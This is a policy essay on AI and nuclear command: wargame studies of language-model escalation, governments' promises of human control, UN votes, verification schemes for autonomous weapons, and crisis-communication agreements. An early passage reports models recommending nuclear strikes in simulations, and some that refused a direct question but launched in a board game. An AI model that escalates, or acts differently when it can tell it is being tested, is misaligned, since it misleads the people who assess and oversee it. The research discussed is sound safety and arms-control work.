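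The participants were also members of the public, and nobody would die if they made a mistake. The pilots who trusted a false engine-fire warning in a simulator are more like the officers in a warning centre, since they were professionals under pressure. Neither group had to decide whether to recommend a nuclear strike. With stakes that high, a general might ignore the software, or he might defer to it because he did not want to make the decision alone.

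### From a game to a probability

To estimate how much AI advice adds to the yearly risk of nuclear war, one would have to multiply three numbers: the chance of a serious crisis, the chance that the software wrongly recommends a nuclear strike during it, and the chance that a leader who would otherwise have held back follows the recommendation. The experiments on language models address only the second, and their results for GPT-5.2 range from under 2 to 100 per cent.

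No design can avoid this problem completely, because every experiment has to offer a limited set of moves. A real leader can stall, telephone the other side or ask for another satellite pass. Real leaders also aren't playing for a score, and they face the consequences of their decisions. Human war games have no real stakes either, so comparing people and models in the same game, as Lamparth and colleagues did, is more informative than the rate for either alone.

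The models' training may distort the results too. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models learned to escalate from the literature on international relations, which covers how crises escalate far more than how they calm down. Fiction may have a similar effect, since thrillers tend to favour crises that escalate. A model given a scenario that resembles a familiar plot may continue the story instead of judging the situation. Nobody has properly tested either idea.

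Some of these errors may understate the danger. The models that refused Touchent's direct question but launched in a board game would have looked safer in a test limited to direct questions. A government might also use a model without the usual safeguards.

No state is known to have put a language model in charge of a launch. Advice from models is the more realistic concern, and the experiments support some precautions for it. A defence ministry that wants to use a model for crisis analysis should ask it the same question many times, in every language its staff will use, with and without a deadline. It should test the complete system, including its standing instructions, and repeat the tests after every update. It should also let the model answer that none of the options is good.

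### An experiment with officers and false alarms

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the King's College games offer limited insight into real escalation. It instead uses concrete scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, and draws on exercises with people. Jensen and colleagues also want expert answers for comparison and studies of people and models working together.

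A more informative experiment would put serving officers and officials through simulated missile alarms, some real and some false. One group would get only the separate satellite and radar reports, a second only an AI model's conclusion and confidence score, and a third both. The researchers would make the model wrong in some cases and vary the deadline without changing the scenario. Participants could call a radar station, ask for more time or recommend waiting. Those in the third group would write down their own judgement before seeing the model's advice, so the researchers could tell when the advice had changed someone's mind.

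The experiment would mainly measure how often each group recommended a launch on a false alarm and how often it dismissed a real attack. It would still have no real stakes and could not estimate how often false alarms will happen. But it could test whether officers catch more of the software's mistakes when they can see the original reports.

If officers without AI wrongly recommended a launch in 10 per cent of false alarms and those shown only the model's conclusion did so in 20 per cent, the experiment would need about 200 participants in each of its three groups, each judging one false alarm, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few armed forces could spare 600 suitable officers, so each officer would probably have to judge several alarms. The organisers would also have to keep false alarms fairly rare, because officers who expect one every time would be more suspicious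 than a real crew.

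## Promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain, France, China, Russia and India, six of the nine nuclear-armed states, have said publicly that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. No treaty contains such a promise. When the UN General Assembly demanded human control of nuclear command systems in December 2025, none of the nine voted in favour.

Some of the promises cover only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Others also cover the information used to make that decision, where AI is more likely to have an influence.

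### Washington, London and Paris in 2022

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, promised to keep a human in the loop when a president decides to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In a joint paper that year, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, quotes this wording.

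The word "informing" extends this promise beyond the final order. A program that alerts the president to an attack under way informs his decision, so a person has to be involved in the warning too. But the promise still allows AI in the warning system. An officer who sees only the program's conclusion and passes it on might count as involved, and each government decides for itself which actions are "critical".

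The joint paper is a political promise by three governments, and any president can replace a posture review. The American promise has survived one change of president so far. In a report for a nuclear treaty conference in 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. This wording is slightly looser than the joint paper's because it omits "all actions critical" to the decision, so one person somewhere between the sensors and the president might be enough to satisfy it.

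An early version of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained almost the same sentence, but the United States removed it. The final version, which 58 states endorsed, contains no promise about nuclear weapons.

### What Congress added

In 2024 Congress passed a law that, according to Kimball, makes it US policy that AI must not weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out the president's decisions. This means a person must act for a launch to go ahead, so a machine that launched missiles after a countdown unless an officer stopped it would violate the principle. The Soviet authorities rejected such a countdown for Perimeter.

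American procedure already meets the standard, since the president has to prove his identity and the crews have to check his order. The law makes that procedure harder to change, because a president cannot repeal it alone. The principle applies only after the president has decided, so it would not stop him from believing a false warning of incoming missiles from a faulty program. The Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would go further by barring AI from making the launch decision, but the president could still act on such a warning.

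### One sentence from Lima

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House published the statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it. China had long resisted talks on nuclear arms, and the first official US–China talks on AI, held that May, had apparently not addressed nuclear decisions.

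Two months before Lima, China did not endorse the Seoul summit's text on military AI, which also called for human involvement in nuclear decisions. The Lima sentence does not cover the information a leader receives or the execution of his order, which may have made it easier for Xi to accept. He may also have preferred a statement by two leaders to a text drafted at a summit run by American allies.

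Biden and Xi did not define human control or announce further talks. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system reported an attack would still be keeping the decision under human control.

### The General Assembly's demand

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by Mexico, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It is much broader than the Lima sentence because it covers whole systems instead of one decision, and applies whether or not they contain AI. An old-fashioned dead hand would therefore fall under it too.

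The resolution also urges "nuclear-weapon States" to publish doctrines confirming that AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they put this into practice. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that term covers only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so the other four nuclear-armed states could argue that the request does not apply to them. The resolution is not legally binding, even though it uses the word "demands".

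Its preamble takes note of the Lima statement and of the British and French promise, but none of the four governments that made these commitments voted for it. The votes and most of the objections in the table come from RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*.

| State | Vote | Position on human control | Objection to the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions | Leaves out AI's possible benefits |
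| Britain | Against | Control and involvement in all critical actions | Same |
| France | Against | Control and involvement in all critical actions | Same |
| Russia | Against | People play a "decisive role" | The nuclear powers should discuss the subject first |
| China | Abstained | Human control over the decision | Similar to the Western objection |
| India | Abstained | Humans should take the decision | Official reasons unconfirmed |
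| Pakistan | Abstained | Unconfirmed | Ignores risks outside command systems, and differences between states |
| Israel | Against | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| North Korea | Against | Unconfirmed; a 2022 law provides for "automatic" retaliation | Unconfirmed |

Argentina and Burundi were the only countries without nuclear weapons to vote against the draft in the Assembly's disarmament committee a month earlier, according to Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The subject was on the Assembly's agenda again for autumn 2026, but the result is unconfirmed.

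Of the states that abstained, India has most clearly promised to keep humans in charge. Its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In October an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, repeated this principle at the UN and said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, thinks India abstained because it wants norms that all states negotiate and that do not put India at a disadvantage as a nuclear power outside the NPT. Ballawar used to work for India's foreign ministry, but this is his own interpretation.

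Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep humans in charge of them. North Korea's law on its nuclear forces, passed in September 2022, calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may mean only that officers have standing orders to retaliate, not that a machine launches the missiles. Either way, the law is the opposite of the reassurance that the Assembly asked for.

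### The 2026 treaty conference

The NPT's members review the treaty about every five years. Their 2026 conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). It was the third failure in a row. Kimball blames the five recognised nuclear powers, which insisted on removing any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations.

The conference therefore produced no joint promise on AI, but the governments' own reports to it were more useful. In its report, Russia stated unusually directly that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. It called this approach an "immutable constant".

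The Russian wording gives humans a decisive role, but not necessarily an exclusive one. It would fit a leader who decides during a crisis whether to activate Perimeter, and it does not specify what the system's crew may do once he is dead. Still, Russia and the United States have now both made written promises, which other governments can quote if either country builds a system that seems to contradict its own.

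An agreed document would also have left out four of the nine nuclear-armed states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The newest promise is also the hardest to define. The day after Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

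These sentences describe different rules. "Any military decisions" would include a ship's automatic gun firing at a missile, a weapon the US Navy is unwilling to give up. Limiting the rule to "major" actions would exclude the gun, but nobody has explained what counts as major. An officer who switches on an autonomous system could claim to be "involved" in everything it does afterwards. The phrase from Lima, "human control over the decision", is stricter.

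Bessent did not say that the understanding covers nuclear strikes, although it ought to, since a nuclear strike is a major military action on any reasonable reading. He mentioned nuclear weapons as another subject of the talks, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*. It is unclear whether the two leaders meant to confirm the Lima statement, replace it or talk about something else.

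The Chinese account is more general. According to Rediff (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This proposal does not mention weapons, so it does not confirm Bessent's version, though it is compatible with it.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The evidence is weaker than for Lima, where both governments published similar words. For now, the understanding is best treated as one minister's summary of a conversation.

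Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that a day earlier he had rejected global regulation of AI. These positions are consistent if he is willing to make a deal with Xi but not to accept rules from the UN.

It is unconfirmed whether Trump and Xi discussed AI in nuclear command when they met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen.

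Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. He also complained that there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war.

### Three rules and seven hard cases

What a rule prohibits depends heavily on its wording, as three possible rules show. The narrowest requires a human to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. A stricter one requires a human to approve each launch. The widest prohibits using AI for warning or advice. In the table, "allowed" means only that the rule would not prohibit the case.

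| Case | A human makes the decision | A human approves each launch | No AI in warning or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A British submarine commander retaliates as a dead prime minister's letter instructs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Perimeter retaliates after its crew has chosen to act | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed if it contains no AI |
| A leader switches on a dead hand, which later launches by itself | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed if it contains no AI |
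| The proposed American dead hand launches in automatic mode | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A president orders a launch because an AI system reports an attack | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| AI proposes the targets and a president approves them | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A president orders a launch because of a fault in an ordinary warning computer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

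None of the rules clearly forbids Perimeter with a human crew, since the officers in the bunker choose whether to retaliate. Its compliance with the launch rule is uncertain because its command rockets fire missiles from silos without any action by the crews there. Perimeter complies only if the rule allows one approval to cover a whole salvo, rather than requiring a separate approval for each missile.

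The decision rule has a larger loophole, because a leader who switches on a fully automatic system can argue that he has already made the decision and the machine is only carrying it out. Lowther and McGiffin defend the automatic mode of their American dead hand in a similar way. The loophole would close if the rule also required a human to give the launch order after learning of the attack that prompted it. This wording would still allow Perimeter's crew and the British commander to act, but it would rule out a launch ordered by a machine.

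A president who trusts an AI assessment poses a different problem, which only the ban on AI in warning and advice would address. He may have only minutes to decide and no evidence except what the software provides. Even if he never questions the software, he meets the two narrower rules because he makes the decision and approves the launch. The 2022 joint paper covers this case better than the Lima statement because it at least requires people to be involved in informing him.

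The wide ban has its own faults. RSIS defines AI in nuclear command as systems trained on large datasets, not systems that follow pre-programmed rules. The ban would therefore not have covered the American computers that produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But it would prohibit a program used only to find innocent explanations for an alarm, which is one of the safer uses of AI in nuclear command.

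Kimball suggests an intermediate rule that would keep AI used for warning physically disconnected from launch authority and ban the use of AI to select nuclear targets, either in peacetime plans or during a war. This would rule out the American dead hand and the AI-proposed targets. It would not protect the president from a wrong assessment, because he is the connection between the warning and the launch. Kimball's proposal that nuclear powers give up plans for prompt retaliation would help him more, because he could then wait for radar data, a telephone call or an explosion before believing the software.

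### Why leaders like the narrow rule

The narrow rule requires leaders to give up almost nothing. Few presidents would want to give a computer program their authority to use nuclear weapons. Governments that make the promise do not have to dismantle a weapon, change a war plan or show anyone their software.

A promise that covers only the final decision also leaves governments free to use AI where their armed forces want it most. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands the American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission, particularly for interpreting large streams of data. A ban on AI in warning and advice could force him to remove tools he already uses.

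This explains how the Trump administration can support human control of nuclear weapons and reject most other international limits on AI. Bjertén and Varella report that when the United States opposed the separate UN resolution on military AI in 2025, it called attempts to determine AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC that the understanding with Xi had "nothing to do with competition". In that sense he is right, because neither country gains an advantage by letting a machine start a nuclear war.

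The rule fits India's existing doctrine. A country that promises to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack has less need for a machine that reacts within seconds, although it must still make sure that someone survives to give the order.

### Why some still resist a binding text

The Western objection that the 2025 resolution ignored the benefits of AI has some basis. The preamble mentions AI's potential for verifying disarmament, but not for preventing false alarms. However, the resolution calls for human control over nuclear command systems that include AI, not a ban on AI in those systems. The three Western powers say they already have such control. Better wording could answer most of the objection.

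Russia's demand that the nuclear powers talk among themselves first amounts in practice to an indefinite delay, though it is reasonable in principle because those powers know how their systems work. Kimball points out that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on what keeping a human in the loop would mean in their own procedures.

Secrecy is a better reason to hesitate. To show that a person really controls a launch, a government might have to reveal who takes over when the leader dies, how long the crews wait and which signals they trust. An enemy could use those details to block retaliation. Pakistan made a related complaint that the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and how much they disclose.

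Governments that fear a first strike on their leaders may also want to keep the option of automatic retaliation. Neither Russia nor North Korea gave this as a reason for its vote, but both have something to lose from a strict rule. Russia has Perimeter, and North Korea's law threatens an automatic response because the country has a small arsenal and a vulnerable leadership, and needs its enemies to believe it would retaliate.

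Finally, the nuclear powers may worry that accepting one rule would lead to demands for more. RSIS thinks they opposed even a non-binding resolution because it might create expectations about how they should behave. Many of the resolution's supporters do want more than it asks for. Zimbabwe (2025) explained that it was voting to demand human control over nuclear weapons until states eliminate them, not to give "a license" to use or threaten to use them. A government that plans to keep its arsenal for decades will be wary of negotiating with states that regard human control as a temporary measure.

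A short agreement among the nuclear powers would avoid several of these problems. It could require a human to give every launch order after learning of the attack, and leave disarmament and AI in warning systems to other talks. The United States, Britain, France, China and India could probably sign it without changing anything they have admitted to doing. Russia could too, if Perimeter's crew is free to refuse, as Valery Yarynich described. If Bruce Blair was right that the crew only carries out mechanical steps, Russia would first have to give the crew that freedom.

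## How compliance could be checked and accidents contained

Suppose a treaty banned drones that choose their own targets but allowed drones that attack only what a pilot has marked. An inspector at an air base could not tell by looking at a truck-hunting drone whether it was legal, because that would depend on its software. Even if the army let her read the code, a technician could load the banned version after she left.

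*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) calls it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon has no autonomous option. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) reports that a US national commission on AI also considered arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for technical solutions. Most proposals therefore check something easier than a drone's future behaviour, such as its visible parts, tests, records or wreckage.

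### Limits that an inspector can see

A ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be the easiest to check. Inspectors at bases and military exercises could look for bomb bays, machine guns and mounting points under the wings. Altmann thinks such a ban would be best but comes too late, because around 40 countries already own armed drones. Inspections would also work better for large aircraft than for the cheap drones used in Ukraine, because a government could store civilian models, pass every inspection and attach explosives when a war began.

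A milder rule might require every armed drone to have a working link to an operator. The Russian V2U drone would probably violate this rule, judging by its wreckage. But a government could evade the rule by fitting a radio receiver that has no effect on the targeting software.

Altmann also suggests that states exchange photographs and sizes of each type of drone, much as European states have done with their tanks. Inspectors would then know what each declared type should look like and could ask about anything new.

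### Watching tests and procedures

Gubrud and Altmann think a large autonomous weapons programme would be difficult to hide, because powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials in their autonomous mode. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they propose routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, build and store nearly autonomous systems. An inspector could read test plans and training manuals. At a test range, she could also compare the number of operators with the number of drones. If three people launch 200 drones that regroup whenever a target moves, they are probably not choosing each target.

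A government could evade monitoring of its weapons tests by running trials in simulation, testing navigation and target recognition separately, or seating people at consoles that control nothing. A country at war can also test its drones on the enemy. A single drone that hunts trucks needs far less testing than a swarm. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that hobbyists have built paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves.

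Inspecting procedures would be more useful under a treaty that allows autonomous weapons within limits, as the Red Cross proposes for weapons that attack equipment. An army could demonstrate that its drone stops searching when its time limit runs out, but the demonstration would be valid only for the software loaded that day.

### Sealed records of each attack

Since nobody can rule out a forbidden attack in advance, Gubrud and Altmann would have armies prove afterwards that a person ordered each one. Their scheme works as follows:

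1. The control station records what the operator saw, her hands on the controls, her commands, and the identities of the operator and her commander. The weapon records when it fired.
2. A program computes a "hash" of each record, a short code that would be different if anyone changed a single bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash and the time. The station also sends its code to a glass box on the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
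4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes, while the army keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, the organisation selects some attacks, at random or because of a complaint, and asks for the recordings. If a recording produces the same hash as before, nobody has altered it.

The delay protects military secrets, because a video of a strike is usually of little use to the enemy a year later. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible, since armies already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks.

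The hash proves that nobody changed the recording later, but the recording could have been false from the start. An army might film an actor at a console while software chose the targets. It could also use undeclared drones without glass boxes. A subtler method needs no forgery: if an operator glances at each target the software suggests and approves it, the log truthfully shows a human command. Gubrud and Altmann foresaw this problem and would require commanders to hold fire unless they can judge the target without relying on machine recognition. Auditors could at least see how long the operator looked. Altmann wrote in 2024 that cheating still needed systematic study.

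Jamming is a bigger practical problem. The scheme relies on radio contact around the moment of the attack, and armies want autonomy largely because jamming cuts that contact. Altmann proposes that drones that destroy themselves send their data to the control station just before the attack, but a jammed drone couldn't. Cheats could blame jamming if the treaty excused missing records, but few armies would join if it treated every missing record as a violation.

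The method could be adapted to a treaty that permits drones that search for targets. The officer's search area, time limit and class of target would be sealed before launch, while the radio still works, and inspectors could later compare them with the place and time of the strike.

### Proving which software a drone runs

A hash can also identify a program. A government could deposit the hash of the approved software for each type of drone. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the government could not later pass off a different program as the approved one. An inspector would then send a drone's computer a challenge, and a protected part of the computer would answer with proof of what software the computer is running. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes this technique, called remote attestation, including a version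 that checks whole swarms. The inspector would learn whether the software matched the deposited hash without seeing the code.

Remote attestation, which checks that a drone is running approved software, normally protects the drone's owner against hackers. Under a treaty, however, inspectors would use it to check the owner, which could take as long as it likes to break the protection in its own workshop. The owner could also add a second computer that doesn't answer the inspector's challenges, or change the software after the inspector leaves. Even if the software does match the approved program, that doesn't show what the program does. Somebody would have to examine the program at least once, which Altmann expects armed forces to reject as far too intrusive.

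Most of the recent research on such checks deals with data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a state declares what it is doing and a verifier tests each claim. The paper also discusses tamper-proof chips that would block forbidden uses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that similar devices might work in drones, but if they could only verify, a state could stop the checks and break its promise at any moment. A device that also blocked forbidden attacks would be a stronger safeguard, but an army would be reluctant to rely on one in battle, because it might fail or the enemy might learn to trigger it. The army could also get around the device by replacing the drone's computer with an ordinary commercial one.

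### Investigating after an attack

Kallenborn would focus on how armies have actually used their drones. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones and lose them in great numbers, so investigators have plenty of wreckage from which they may recover flight logs, images and video. A drone with no means of receiving commands is strong evidence of autonomous use. Sensors might also record signs of autonomy, such as reactions too fast for a human or hundreds of drones adapting together to events. But a large group that merely follows programmed GPS routes can look similar.

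Kallenborn also thinks the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously. This may be true of drones that recognise trucks in video, but the Harpy could find radars by itself without one in the early 1990s.

An army could evade investigators by encrypting a drone's data or making the drone destroy itself. The side that was attacked usually holds the wreckage and has a motive to blame its enemy, so neutral experts would need early access. Investigations would work better if combined with sealed records. If each legal drone carried a registered number, the treaty organisation could use it to request the sealed record of that attack, and using an unregistered drone would be a violation.

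### How likely detection has to be

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation if they catch enough to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose that a government gains 3 from cheating if nobody finds out, but loses 6 if somebody does, because of sanctions, lost allies and rivals who build the same weapon. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth on average:

3 × (1 − *p*) − 6 × *p* = 3 − 9*p*

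This is negative only if *p* is greater than one third. More generally, the chance of detection has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

| Gain if undetected | Loss if detected | Detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | More than 14% |
| 3 | 6 | More than 33% |
| 6 | 6 | More than 50% |
| 12 | 6 | More than 67% |
| 54 | 6 | More than 90% |

A gain of 1 might be a drone that saves an army some pilots, and a gain of 54 might be a swarm that could destroy an enemy's air force on the first day of a war.

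Sealed records suit the first weapon much better. If the treaty organisation audited 2 per cent of attacks and always recognised an autonomous one, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of catching an army that made 21 such attacks. The chance would reach 90 per cent only after 114 attacks. A decisive swarm might win the war before then, and a victorious government might not fear the penalty. Gubrud and Altmann similarly consider their measures sufficient for weapons against people and non-strategic military targets, but think strategic weapons may need stronger ones.

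The chance of detection needed to deter cheating also rises when a government suspects its rival of cheating. The formula assumes that an honest government loses nothing, but if it expects to lose 2 because its rival is cheating, it will cheat too unless the chance of detection exceeds 56 per cent. Verification therefore has to deter each government from cheating and also reassure it that its rivals are complying.

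Nuclear treaties show that strong verification is possible. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of treaty had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems did. But governments have largely stopped building such systems. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

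### Human control inside a nuclear command system

Inspectors would have to check in peacetime that no system can go from sensor data to a missile launch without a person's involvement, because an audit after an automated nuclear launch would come too late. It is very hard to prove that no such system exists.

Foreign observers could watch a missile crew receive a practice order and see that nothing happens until the officers act. This would prove that the crew can control a launch, but the missile might still be launched without them. The Soviet Perimeter system, for example, could launch missiles by remote command, yet a visitor to one of their silos might have seen an ordinary drill. Foreign intelligence can also track flight tests, but Perimeter's 1984 test looked routine from outside.

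Sealed records might reveal more. A government could deposit hashes of its records of exercises and false alarms, then show its rivals some of the originals years later, after changing the procedures. The rivals could learn who made each decision and whether officers had seen separate satellite and radar reports, but not how far the officers trusted the software. A government could also stage an exercise or leave out an embarrassing alarm. Even so, this would go well beyond the vague understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026.

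The calculation gives some reason for optimism, because most leaders would gain little from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. If breaking the rule brought a gain of 0.5 and being caught brought a loss of 6, an 8 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter them. A leader who fears a first strike on the capital might value automation much more, and might not even mind detection, because a dead hand (a system that retaliates automatically if the leadership is destroyed) deters only enemies who know about it.

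### The rules that two navies made in 1972

Some rules need no inspectors, because when opposing forces meet, each can see whether the other is following them. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and pointed guns at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in two days.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required ships to stay well clear of each other and to use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and pilots could not stage mock attacks on them. Each government had to give three to five days' notice of activities at sea that endangered ships or aircraft. After a collision or other incident, the two governments exchanged information through naval attachés,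 and their officers met every year to review complaints.

The agreement did not limit the size of the fleets or where they could sail, and it set no fixed distances. Dangerous incidents became less common but did not stop. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. Rules for safe encounters could not settle whether the Americans had a right to be there. Still, Horowitz and Scharre, writing for CNAS in 2021, listed the agreement among the measures the two superpowers used to avoid miscalculation.

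### An agreement for autonomous systems

Horowitz, Scharre and Kahn all want a similar agreement for autonomous systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes it as a forum where states would share information about how they use military systems that include machine learning. He thinks it could build on the existing American and Chinese talks about incidents at sea.

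The 1972 rules would need some changes, because they assume that a captain is on board. Suppose an armed patrol boat with no crew and no contact with its owner approaches a foreign frigate. The boat could broadcast a standard *signal* that it is operating autonomously, so the frigate's captain would not mistake its silence for a threat. The rules could also set a *keep-out distance*, say three kilometres, at which the boat must turn away. This may be easier for software to follow than an order to stay "well clear". If the boat kept coming, its owner would have a *duty to explain* within hours whether anyone had ordered this, and to recall other boats with the same fault.

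Each rule could be abused. A frigate could push autonomous boats out of disputed waters by sailing towards them, unless the rule also stopped crewed ships from approaching them. A government could test a rival's defences and blame a malfunction. The rival would believe this excuse less each time, though the government could make it more credible by handing over a record whose hash it had deposited earlier. The signal would also help an enemy find the boat, so navies would turn it off in a war. But the agreement is meant to prevent war and would be useful mainly in peacetime.

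CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) examined confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, where militaries have little experience of operating them near rivals. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether an incidents agreement is feasible. After a workshop, one participant thought that people had spent more hours on such measures for these systems that day than in all the time before.

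### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to both governments' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries' armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* said the Chinese statement gave few details about the memorandum.

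The channel seems intended mainly for civilian AI. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. If an autonomous drone sank a patrol boat, the military memorandum might apply instead, but neither government has said so.

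Governments can report only the incidents they know about. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. China's government has more power over its companies but divides their supervision among several agencies. An army should know more about its own drones than a regulator knows about a company's software, but it may be more reluctant to admit a fault.

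It is unconfirmed whether the AI channel is operating or whether the two militaries have signed their memorandum. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the channel but did not say it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* was still asking what would count as an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the channel. The summit on 19 November brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

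A working hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Pentagon said that China declined.
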